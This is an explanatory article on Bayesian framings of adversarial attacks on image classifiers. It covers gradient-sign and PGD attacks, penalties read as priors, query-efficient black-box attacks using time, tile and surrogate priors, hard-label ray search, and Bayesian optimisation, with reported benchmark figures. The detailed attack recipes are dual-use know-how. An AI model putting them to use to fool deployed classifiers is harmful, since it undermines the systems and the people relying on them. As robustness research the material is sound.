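# Posterior Sampling and Priors in Generating Adversarial Examples

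## What does it mean to build an adversarial example with a prior or a posterior?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a neural network had classified correctly and made changes too faint for a person to notice. In the published examples, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

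Attackers usually make adversarial examples by optimisation. They compute the gradient of the model's error, which measures how the error responds to a small change in each pixel, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the error. But an attacker is usually uncertain about how the model under attack (the victim model) works inside, or about which of many possible alterations to use. Bayesian methods represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the attacker consults the victim model or the data, and the posterior is the distribution after updating on that evidence.

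### Attacks that follow the gradient

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and L(x, y) the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on that input. For most classifiers the loss is the cross-entropy, which equals −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Raising the loss and lowering that probability are therefore the same thing. An attack is a constrained maximisation:

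x′ = arg max L(x′, y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The formula describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and minimises L(x′, t) instead.

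The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solves the problem in one step. It replaces the loss by a straight-line approximation around x, for which the best L∞ perturbation has a closed form:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. FGSM finds the exact optimum for logistic regression but only an approximation for a deep network, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

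Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore took many short steps of size α and recomputed the gradient at each new point. This is iterated FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and warned that none of these methods guarantees a misclassification.

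Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form, for any norm:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sₜ)

Here Π is projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it, and sₜ is the step of unit length that best aligns with the gradient at xₜ. Under L∞ that step is the sign of the gradient, so the update is the same as in iterated FGSM; under L2 it is the gradient divided by its length. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also started each run at a random point inside the ε-ball, the set of all inputs within the budget. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The final losses fell in a narrow band, yet the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. A single image therefore has a great many distinct adversarial examples of roughly equal strength, and which one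 an optimiser returns is fairly arbitrary.

An older family of attacks penalises the size of the perturbation instead of setting a hard limit on it. Szegedy and colleagues minimised c·|r| + L(x + r, t), where r is the perturbation and the first term is the penalty. Carlini and Wagner moved the weight c to the other term and minimised ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation and f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the target label. They searched for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.

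### What the attacker can see

All of these formulas need the gradient, which the attacker has only in the white-box setting, with access to the victim's weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker can observe only the victim's outputs.

One option is a query attack, in which the attacker submits chosen inputs and learns from the model's outputs. If the outputs include the loss, or scores from which the attacker can compute it, the attacker can estimate one component of the gradient by changing one coordinate slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Estimating the full gradient one coordinate at a time takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single ImageNet photograph.

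The other way is a transfer attack, in which the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on their own surrogate model and submits the result to the victim. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that this can work, but unevenly. Among six models that classify digits, examples made for one model caused error rates on another from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The attacker does not know how well examples will transfer from their surrogate to the victim.

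### Bayes' rule and the four unknowns

Bayes' rule says how to revise a belief. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

p(h | e) = p(e | h) · p(h) / p(e)

The prior p(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before seeing the evidence e. The likelihood p(e | h) is the probability of e if h is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(e), so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior p(h | e). An attacker with a posterior can keep only its most probable value (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate), average over it, or sample values in proportion to their posterior probability. Sampling often uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of random-walk algorithms that does not need p(e).

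The hypothesis h can be any of four things, and the choice separates the methods more sharply than their names do.

| Unknown | Evidence | Use of the distribution | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's gradient | Query answers, earlier gradient estimates | Step along the best estimate | Query |
| The victim's loss function | Losses at inputs already tried | Choose the next input to try | Query |
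| The model's weights | Training data | Raise the loss averaged over many models | Transfer |
| The adversarial input | The loss at that input | Draw inputs, or keep the most probable one | Mostly white-box |

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) pointed out in *Prior Convictions* that a query attacker already has some information about the gradient, since gradients at successive steps resemble each other and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. They call such information a prior. They use the word loosely, for any side information that helps to predict the gradient, and they update the prior with a bandit algorithm (a method for learning from trial and feedback) instead of Bayes' rule.

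An attacker who treats the whole loss function as unknown can model it with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point. This is Bayesian in the strict sense, with each query as a data point.

The evidence can also come from training data. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the posterior p(w | D) over a network's weights w, given training data D. The attacker draws several weight settings from an approximation to this posterior and looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss across all of them. This procedure uses no evidence about the victim, so the attacker has to assume that the victim resembles a draw from the posterior.

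The adversarial input is the strangest of the four to give a prior, because the attacker chooses it and so isn't uncertain about it in the ordinary way. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives it a uniform prior over the ε-ball and uses exp(γ·L(x′, y)) as the likelihood, with γ > 0. The posterior has more density where the victim's loss is higher. As γ grows, it concentrates on the inputs with the highest loss in the ball, which is where a perfect PGD attack would end. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) reaches the same relation from the defender's side. It recovers standard adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case attacks, by shrinking a distribution over attacks to a single point and using a single estimate of the weights.

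### Penalties and budgets as priors

The link between the older attacks and Bayes' rule takes two lines of algebra. A penalised attack minimises

c₁ · D(x, x′) + c₂ · f(x′)

where D is a distance, f is now any loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and c₁ and c₂ are positive weights. Reverse the sign and take the exponential, and the sum becomes a product:

exp(−c₁ · D(x, x′)) × exp(−c₂ · f(x′))

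The x′ that minimises the sum also maximises the product. The first factor, scaled to integrate to one, is a prior over inputs near x, and the second acts as the likelihood. The penalty is therefore the negative log prior, up to a constant, and the solution of a penalised attack is a MAP estimate.

*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) defines an adversarial distribution as this product. The shape of the prior depends on the choice of distance. Squared L2 distance gives a Gaussian centred on the original image. Before truncation to the valid pixel range, its variance in each coordinate is 1/(2c₁), so doubling the penalty c₁ halves the variance. L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

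The same correspondence appears wherever people use regularisers. *LiBRe* (2021), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, notes that the weight-decay penalty in ordinary training is a Gaussian prior on the network's weights. *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021) studies a different kind of attack, which reconstructs private training images from gradients that a participant has shared, and recovers the regularisers of several earlier attacks as log priors on images.

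A hard budget can also be expressed as a prior, one that is constant inside the ε-ball and zero outside. Inside the ball, the log prior is constant, so it doesn't move the maximum. Outside, it is minus infinity, which rules the point out. Maximising the posterior is then the same as the constrained maximisation from the beginning. This makes FGSM and PGD approximate MAP searches under a flat prior, though few people who run them would describe them that way. Calling an attack "MAP" therefore adds nothing by itself. A Bayesian method adds something only if its prior carries real information or it uses more of the posterior than its peak.

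The likelihood is also questionable. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy loss and c₂ = 1, the second factor is exactly p(t | x′), the probability that the victim model assigns to the target label, and Bayes' rule applies as written. In the untargeted case, the factor is 1/p(y | x′) raised to some power. This is never below one and has no upper limit, so it cannot be a probability. Ding and colleagues concede that theirs is not a usual likelihood and does not correspond to a particular noise model. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021), which trains a small recurrent network to choose the attack steps, uses the same reciprocal when it explains its regulariser as a Gaussian prior. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) prove that for a continuous loss on the bounded range of pixel values, the untargeted factor can still be scaled to a proper density. But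 the "evidence" in such a posterior is a score that the attacker designed rather than an observation.

The weights c₁ and c₂ also have no natural values. When Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that produces a misclassification, they are, in Bayesian terms, weakening the prior until the MAP estimate fools the classifier. Someone who treated the prior as a statement of belief would not adjust it after seeing the result.

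### Three candidates

Suppose an attacker has three candidate perturbations. The prior weights each one by how acceptable it is, with most of the weight on the least conspicuous, and the likelihood is the chance that a given perturbation fools the victim.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of success | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
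| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The products sum to 0.28, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. We can also read the table as counts. If we draw 1,000 perturbations from the prior and try them all, about 700 are of the first kind, and 70 of those succeed. The second kind gives 120 successes and the third gives 90. Each candidate's posterior probability is its share of the 280 successes.

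Pure loss maximisation ignores the prior and picks the third candidate, while MAP picks the second. Sampling returns all three in the proportions 25 to 43 to 32, so the first candidate, which usually fails, makes up a quarter of the draws. The MAP choice is also sensitive to c₂. Doubling c₂ squares the likelihoods and changes the posteriors to 0.04, 0.45 and 0.51, so MAP then picks the third candidate too.

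There are too many candidate images to list, so the sampler has to move through a space with thousands of dimensions. Langevin dynamics, an MCMC method, takes gradient steps and adds random noise to each. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik show that running it on the penalised problem yields samples from their adversarial distribution, so in practice their sampler differs from a plain gradient attack mainly in the added noise. That noise has a large effect in high dimensions. A Gaussian prior centred on the unaltered image has its peak there, but a draw from it typically lies about σ√d away, where σ is the standard deviation and d is the number of dimensions.

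### What the attacker hopes to gain

If the attacker cared only about success and could compute the likelihoods exactly, using a prior would only hurt. In the example, the third candidate succeeds 90% of the time, the MAP choice 60%, and a random draw from the posterior 57%. A prior or posterior can help only when the attacker lacks some information, when plain gradient search fails to find the best point, or when the attacker has a goal other than success. Researchers claim four such advantages.

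The first benefit is fewer queries. If a prior already predicts much of the gradient or the loss, the attacker needs less information from the victim. Ilyas and colleagues claim this benefit for their method. A fair test compares the number of queries at the same perturbation budget and success rate against the same victim.

Li and colleagues claim that the Bayesian approach improves transfer. A perturbation that works on many plausible networks should depend less on the quirks of one surrogate. But an attacker could also attack several ordinary networks together without a posterior, and the Bayesian version has to outperform that attack using the same amount of compute.

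Sampling produces varied adversarial examples almost by definition, which is useful to a defender who wants to find many weaknesses or train against them. PGD with random restarts also produces varied examples, and Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir interpret it as sampling from an implicit adversarial distribution. A proper sampler draws from an explicitly stated distribution, provided it runs long enough to converge.

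The last claim is that the adversarial examples are plausible. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace the Gaussian around the original image with a generative model, so that "close" means "looks like a natural variant of this picture". *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) extends this by centring the distribution on a concept, represented by a set of images, instead of on one image. Such attacks may change pixels far more than an ε-ball would allow, so their success rates are not comparable with those of attacks confined to the ball.

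## How do priors about the gradient save queries?

A query attacker runs PGD on an estimate of the gradient g = ∇ₓL(x, y), and can measure the slope of the loss along any direction, not only along single coordinates. For a direction u of unit length and a small step h,

u · g ≈ (L(x + hu, y) − L(x, y)) / h

Finite differences can estimate the gradient one coordinate at a time. Ilyas and colleagues calculate that this takes 268,204 queries for Inception-v3, a classifier with 268,203 input values. PGD requires a new gradient at every step.

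An attacker can often succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. With an L∞ budget of 0.05 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), the single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. The estimate therefore needs to point only roughly in the direction of the true gradient. The usual measure of this alignment is the cosine between the two, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

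### What random directions reveal

The standard method draws q random directions, measures the slope along each, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. If the directions are perpendicular, the sum is the projection of the gradient g onto the space they span. The squared cosine between g and a random direction in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the squared cosine between g and its projection onto q perpendicular directions averages q/d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Fifty random directions give a root-mean-square cosine of √(50/150,528), or about 0.018, and doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries.

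A better formula for estimating the gradient g would not save many queries. If the q query directions are the rows of a matrix A and the measured slopes form a vector b, then Ag = b. This system has far fewer equations than unknowns, and least squares picks its shortest solution, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the leading query attack when Ilyas and colleagues wrote, computes Aᵀb. Random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular, which makes AAᵀ nearly the identity matrix, so the two estimates are close. Ilyas and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between them, but it is loose. For 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions, it limits the difference between the two estimates' inner products with g to 1.25‖g‖², although that difference can never exceed ‖g‖². They also show that least squares has the lowest variance when g is completely unknown, so an attacker has to know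 something about g beforehand to save queries.

### Earlier steps and neighbouring pixels

One source of knowledge about the gradient is the attack's own earlier steps. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9. They call this the time-dependent prior. Suppose the attacker keeps the old estimate as one extra direction and adds q = 50 new random ones at each step. If the old errors are unrelated to the way the gradient turns, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient settles at roughly (q/d)/(1 − 0.9²). The cosine is then about 0.042 instead of 0.018. Reaching 0.042 without the prior would take about five times as many queries per step.

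The other source is the image. Ilyas and colleagues measured how similar the gradient is at neighbouring pixels by averaging it over square tiles, and found that the blurred version still pointed in a similar direction to the original. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels replace every 36 unknowns with one. This data-dependent prior discards all detail finer than a tile. It still saves queries for random search if the tiled gradient has a cosine above 1/6 with the original, because the 36-fold gain from the smaller space then outweighs the loss in squared cosine.

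Their bandit algorithm combines the two. It maintains a running guess v of the gradient, with one entry per tile and colour channel, and copies each entry across its tile whenever it needs a full-size image. Each round under an L2 budget works as follows:

1. Draw a random Gaussian vector u and form two variants of the guess, v + au and v − au, where a sets how far to explore.
2. Query the victim at x + h(v + au) and at x + h(v − au).
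3. Shift v along u in proportion to the difference between the two losses, towards the variant that raised the loss more.
4. Move the image a short step along v, project it back into the budget, and begin the next round with the same v.

Under L∞, a multiplicative update replaces the shift and keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The bandit attack moves the image after every two queries. NES, as Ilyas and colleagues configured it, used 100 queries for each step under L∞ and 10 under L2, and discarded its gradient estimate after each step.

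They tested the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries for each. These are the results against Inception-v3:

| Attack | Norm | Failure rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | L∞ | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, time prior | L∞ | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, both priors | L∞ | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| NES | L2 | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
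| Bandit, time prior | L2 | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| Bandit, both priors | L2 | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Average query counts over successful attacks are misleading when success rates differ. Under L∞, the time prior alone averages slightly more queries than NES only because it also succeeds on harder images. It needed 30% fewer queries on the images that NES solved. Using both priors reduces queries on those images by a factor of 2.5 under L∞ and 2.9 under L2 (the paper's text gives a factor of five for L2, which its own table does not support).

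The gain in reliability also depends on the victim model. Against VGG16 under L2, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, though Ilyas and colleagues used settings tuned on Inception-v3. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, found a similar pattern with a different budget. The bandit attack used far fewer queries than NES on all three victim models but succeeded less often on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

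### A surrogate's gradient as an extra direction

An attacker who owns a surrogate model can compute its gradient without querying the victim at all. Let α be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along the surrogate's direction and along q random directions perpendicular to it, then projects g onto the space they span. The surrogate's direction contributes α² to the squared cosine. The remaining 1 − α² lies spread over the other d − 1 dimensions, of which the attacker samples q. The mean squared cosine is therefore

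α² + (1 − α²) · q/(d − 1)

For d = 150,528, q = 50 and α = 0.1, the mean squared cosine is 0.01 + 0.00033, so the root-mean-square cosine is about 0.102. Even a surrogate whose gradient is almost perpendicular to the victim's improves the estimate more than fivefold.

| Surrogate's cosine α | Combined cosine with 50 random directions | Random directions needed for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 50 |
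| 0.01 | 0.021 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 1,555 |
| 0.3 | 0.301 | 13,593 |

Cheng and colleagues use the surrogate differently in their prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF). Instead of giving the surrogate's unit gradient v its own measurement, they tilt every random direction towards it:

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · wᵢ

Here wᵢ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and λ sets the strength of the tilt. The estimate is the average of the directions uᵢ, each multiplied by its measured slope. Setting λ = 1/d amounts to using no prior. Cheng and colleagues derive the λ that minimises the expected squared error, after allowing for the best rescaling of the estimate:

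λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1)

This holds when α² lies between 1/(d + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). Below that range, λ* is 0 and the method searches only perpendicular to v. Above it, λ* is 1 and the method returns v without using any queries on random directions. For Inception-v3 and q = 50, the limits correspond to cosines of about 0.002 and 0.019. The upper limit is low, but 50 random directions alone would reach a cosine of only about 0.014.

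The attacker has to estimate α, which is the slope along v divided by ‖g‖, the length of g. Measuring the slope along v takes one extra query. To estimate ‖g‖, the attacker measures the slope along ten random directions, averages the squares, multiplies by d and takes the square root. This works because the average squared slope along a random direction is ‖g‖²/d. Cheng and colleagues re-estimate ‖g‖ every ten steps, since it changes slowly.

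"Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior" reports tests of P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet images under an L2 budget, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Against Inception-v3, the average number of queries fell from 1,309 without the surrogate to 745 with it, while the success rate rose from 97.7% to 98.1%. Against ResNet-50, whose architecture is close to the surrogate's, the average fell from 673 to 265, with 99.6% success both times. Part of this gain overlaps with the gain from tiling. When both versions used a tile prior, the surrogate reduced the average on Inception-v3 only from 910 to 649.

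The surrogate also becomes less useful during an attack. Its gradient agrees best with the victim's near the original image, and Cheng and colleagues found that both the agreement and λ* fell as the attack went on. The theory behind such methods is still incomplete. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyses how fast P-RGF and a variant that reuses past gradients converge, but leaves non-convex functions, such as the loss of a deep network, to future work.

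### Victims that return only a label

An attacker cannot take finite differences of the loss when the victim returns only its top label, because the label stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary. Ray-search attacks instead replace the loss with R(θ), the distance from the original image along direction θ to the nearest point where the victim's label becomes wrong (or, in a targeted attack, becomes the target). R is mostly smooth, and the attacker searches for the θ that minimizes it. Finding a single value of R takes a binary search, which uses many queries.

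An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, avoids most of these searches. It turns the ray slightly and queries the label at the old distance R(θ). In an untargeted attack, the boundary is further away along the new ray if the label is still correct, and closer if it is wrong. One query thus gives the sign of the slope but not its size. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* that, for large q, the mean squared cosine is about 2/π of what exact slopes would give, a loss of 36%.

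Ma and colleagues add surrogates to this search. R on the surrogate also comes from a binary search, so the attacker can't differentiate it directly. Instead, they find the point where the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary and take the gradient of a margin at that point. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. They prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of R. They then make all the directions, both random and from the surrogates, perpendicular to one another.

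In Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler of the two attacks, every direction gets one query and a weight of +1 or −1, so even a good surrogate's direction counts no more than a random one. With 50 directions and a surrogate that matches the victim perfectly, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is only 1/√50, or 0.14. Prior-OPT instead uses the signs of the random directions to merge them into one. It then uses binary searches to measure the slopes along that merged direction and each surrogate direction, which gives better surrogates more weight.

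The largest gains came against CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which Ma and colleagues used as an image classifier. They counted an attack as successful if it found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 12.27. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images, Prior-OPT with one ResNet-50 surrogate on 51.4%, and Prior-OPT with five surrogates on 89.8%. The 1,000 test images included only those that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may favour transfer. Using a surrogate also takes more computing time. In a test against ResNet-101, an attack with 10,000 queries took 342 seconds per image with one surrogate and 112 seconds without.

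Priors helped targeted attacks less. Against GC ViT, an image transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a success rate of 24.7% at 5,000 queries, compared with 8.5% for Sign-OPT. By 20,000 queries the rates were nearly equal, at 60.7% for Prior-OPT and 61.2% for Sign-OPT.

A surrogate can also supply the starting point. Against another transformer, ViT, Prior-OPT with a single surrogate reached an average L2 distance of 26.6 after 1,000 queries from a random start, and 8.7 when it began from a PGD attack on that surrogate. For small query budgets, where the attack starts can matter more than how well it estimates gradients. (Defenders exploit a related idea when they reuse past perturbations as starting points in adversarial training.)

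### Where a posterior comes in

None of these attacks computes a posterior. The bandit's v is a single guess with no measure of uncertainty, and its learning rate comes from a grid search. P-RGF comes closer, since it checks the surrogate against the victim before relying on it, but its λ* minimises an average over random query directions with g fixed, and it has no probability distribution over gradients.

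Treating the problem with Bayes' rule takes only a Gaussian prior on the gradient, g ~ N(0, Σ), and a noise variance σ² for the measurements. If the measurements are b = Ag plus noise, the posterior is also Gaussian, with mean

ĝ = ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹b

Suppose Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that every direction is equally likely. As the noise goes to zero, ĝ becomes Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹b, the least-squares estimate from earlier. The NES estimate is therefore already close to a posterior mean under a prior that contains no information about direction.

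Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, replace that prior with one in which neighbouring pixels are correlated. They use a Gaussian Markov random field, a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix has non-zero entries only for nearby pixels. Three or four parameters describe the matrix, and for ImageNet they fit these with ten queries on each of ten separate images. The matrix acts as a convolution, so they can use the fast Fourier transform to make the calculations feasible without decomposing a matrix with 150,528 rows. They query along smooth, low-frequency wave patterns, where the gradient varies most under the prior, and then take one FGSM step with the sign of ĝ.

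With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, the attack by Sahu and colleagues succeeded on 95.2% of images against VGG16, using 57 queries on average over its successes. The bandit attack with both priors reached 85.8% with 141 queries, and NES reached 72.5% with 453. NES rose to 84.4% when it used the same wave patterns, so some of the improvement comes from the query directions and not from the posterior. Parsimonious, an attack based on combinatorial search that estimates no gradient, reached 99.1% with 165 queries, and it also had the higher success rate on the two other victim models. Sahu and colleagues' attack leads only when the budget is below about 450 queries.

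Sahu and colleagues isolated the effect of the prior on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by running the same attack with an identity covariance. That version performed worse than white-box FGSM at every query budget, whereas the version with the correlated prior overtook FGSM after about 75 queries. They credit information from other images for the estimate outperforming the exact gradient, which FGSM uses. Another possible reason is that the exact gradient describes the loss only close to x, and a smoother direction may work better over a full-length step.

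Even here the attacker uses only the posterior mean, ĝ. Because the posterior is Gaussian, its mean is also its peak, so ĝ is a MAP estimate, equivalent to least squares with a penalty on rough gradients. The attacker could use the posterior covariance to choose the most informative next query, but the attack fixes its query directions in advance. Bayesian optimisation does use uncertainty to choose queries, and it can use a surrogate's loss as the mean of its Gaussian process.

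### When the prior is wrong

A wrong prior does little harm if the attacker tests it. In the projection formula, a useless surrogate direction wastes one measurement and leaves the other 50 intact. P-RGF reduces λ* when α is low. Against VGG-16, Cheng and colleagues measured success rates of 99.8% with no surrogate, 97.8% with λ fixed at 0.5, and 99.6% with the adaptive version. Some defences make the surrogate nearly useless. Against a network that denoises each input before classification, the surrogate raised success only from 50.3% to 51.4%, while the tile prior alone raised it to 83.7%.

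Relying on the surrogate alone works much worse. Ma and colleagues removed the random directions from Prior-OPT and ran targeted attacks on GC ViT with one ResNet-50 surrogate. The success rate was 2.3% at both 2,000 and 20,000 queries, while Sign-OPT, with no surrogate, had reached 61.2% by 20,000. Random directions guarantee a minimum average accuracy for the gradient estimate regardless of the surrogate, and they let the attack keep improving.

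Testing also uses queries, especially when each test is a binary search. In Ma and colleagues' approximate analysis, a single surrogate makes the gradient estimate more accurate once α² exceeds 2/(πd), which is a cosine of only 0.002 for a 224 by 224 image. That threshold does not count the queries used by the searches. Against ViT, a ResNet-50 surrogate helped at first, with an average perturbation of 22.7 after 2,000 queries, compared with 25.3 for Sign-OPT. But after 10,000 queries the average was 5.2, compared with 4.6 for Sign-OPT. Adding a transformer as a second surrogate reduced the 5.2 to 3.6.

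Assumptions about the shape of the gradient are harder to correct than a bad surrogate. If the useful gradient varies within a tile, the bandit cannot learn that variation from any number of queries, because its v cannot represent it. A Gaussian prior gives every direction some probability, so enough data would eventually override it. But 1,000 queries measure at most 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the attacker's beliefs about the rest still come from the prior.

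## How does Bayesian optimisation find an adversarial example?

Bayesian optimisation puts a prior on the loss function over all perturbations within the budget, whereas a prior on the gradient describes the loss only near the current image. Each query changes the predicted loss at other perturbations too, and the attacker uses those predictions to choose the next query.

### Predicting the loss of an untried perturbation

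Let f(δ) be the victim's loss on x + δ. A Gaussian process (GP) treats the values of f at any set of perturbations as jointly Gaussian. The attacker must choose a prior mean m(δ), the loss expected before any query, and a kernel k(δ, δ′), the prior covariance between the losses at two perturbations. A common kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the perturbations divided by a length scale. This kernel makes the losses at nearby perturbations similar and those at distant ones almost independent.

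After T queries, let **y** be the vector of observed losses and **m** the vector of prior means at the same points. Let **K** hold the kernel values between all pairs of queried points, and **k** those between δ and each queried point. Without observation noise, the posterior at δ is Gaussian with

mean μ(δ) = m(δ) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − **m**)

variance σ²(δ) = k(δ, δ) − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**

Suppose the prior mean is zero and the attacker has observed a loss of 0.2 at a single perturbation. At another perturbation, with r = 1 between the two, the kernel value is exp(−½) = 0.607. The posterior mean there is 0.607 × 0.2 = 0.121, and the variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632. Far from the observed perturbation, the kernel value is nearly zero, so the mean stays near 0 and the variance near 1.

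An acquisition function turns the mean and variance into a score for each candidate query. The upper confidence bound is μ(δ) + βσ(δ), where a larger β gives more weight to uncertain points. Expected improvement is the average of max(f(δ) − f\*, 0) under the posterior, where f\* is the highest loss so far. In the example, expected improvement is 0.279 at r = 1 and 0.307 far from the observed point, so the attacker explores far away. If the observed loss were 1 instead of 0.2, the scores would be 0.159 and 0.083, and the attacker would stay close to the observed point.

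### The attack loop

Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, apply this to image classifiers that return a probability for every label. Their objective is the log probability of the strongest wrong label minus that of the correct one, so any positive value is a success. They search over a small grid of numbers instead of a full-size perturbation:

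1. Draw five random grids and query the victim with each.
2. Fit the GP, including its length scales, to all the values observed so far.
3. Find the grid that maximises expected improvement. This step uses computing time but no queries.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by copying each entry across a block of pixels. Project the result onto the ε-ball and add it to the image.
5. Query the victim. Stop if the value is positive or the query budget has run out. Otherwise, add the new value to the data and go back to step 2.

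Shukla and colleagues search over a grid because an input to Inception-v3 has 3 × 299 × 299 = 268,203 values, and they considered a direct search in that space practically infeasible. One difficulty is that if every coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, two random points are about 423 units apart. With a length scale of 1, the kernel value between them is effectively zero, so querying one point gives the attacker essentially no information about the other. The attacker can choose longer length scales, but Shukla and colleagues fit a separate one for each coordinate, so a direct search would require estimating 268,203 of them from a few hundred losses. Even with a well-chosen kernel, 200 queries cannot cover 268,203 independent directions.

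The grids they tried for ImageNet had between 48 and 972 entries. Using a grid applies the bandit attack's tile prior to the perturbation instead of the gradient. In their MNIST tests, smaller grids did better than using all 784 pixels, but a grid of only nine entries did worse than somewhat larger ones, probably because it could not represent enough successful perturbations.

With an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 200 queries, the attack succeeded on 74.2% of images against ResNet50, 81.6% against Inception-v3 and 63.0% against VGG16. Successful attacks took 13 to 22 queries on average. Parsimonious, the combinatorial attack, had success rates of 72.3%, 70.8% and 60.2%, and averaged about 80 queries. Above 1,000 queries, both Parsimonious and the bandit attack did better than Bayesian optimisation.

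Successful attacks took a median of six queries against each of the three victims. The first five queries are random, so at least half of these attacks needed at most one query chosen by the GP. The GP had only five data points for up to 972 unknowns when it chose that query, so the coarse grid and the fairly large ε must explain much of the success.

*BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar attack. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) describes it as splitting the input space into lower-dimensional subspaces, with a local model for each. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented the GP version of the attack and allowed it 1,000 queries per image. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on at least 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images (small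 colour photographs) against each of three victim models, using 81 to 93 queries on average.

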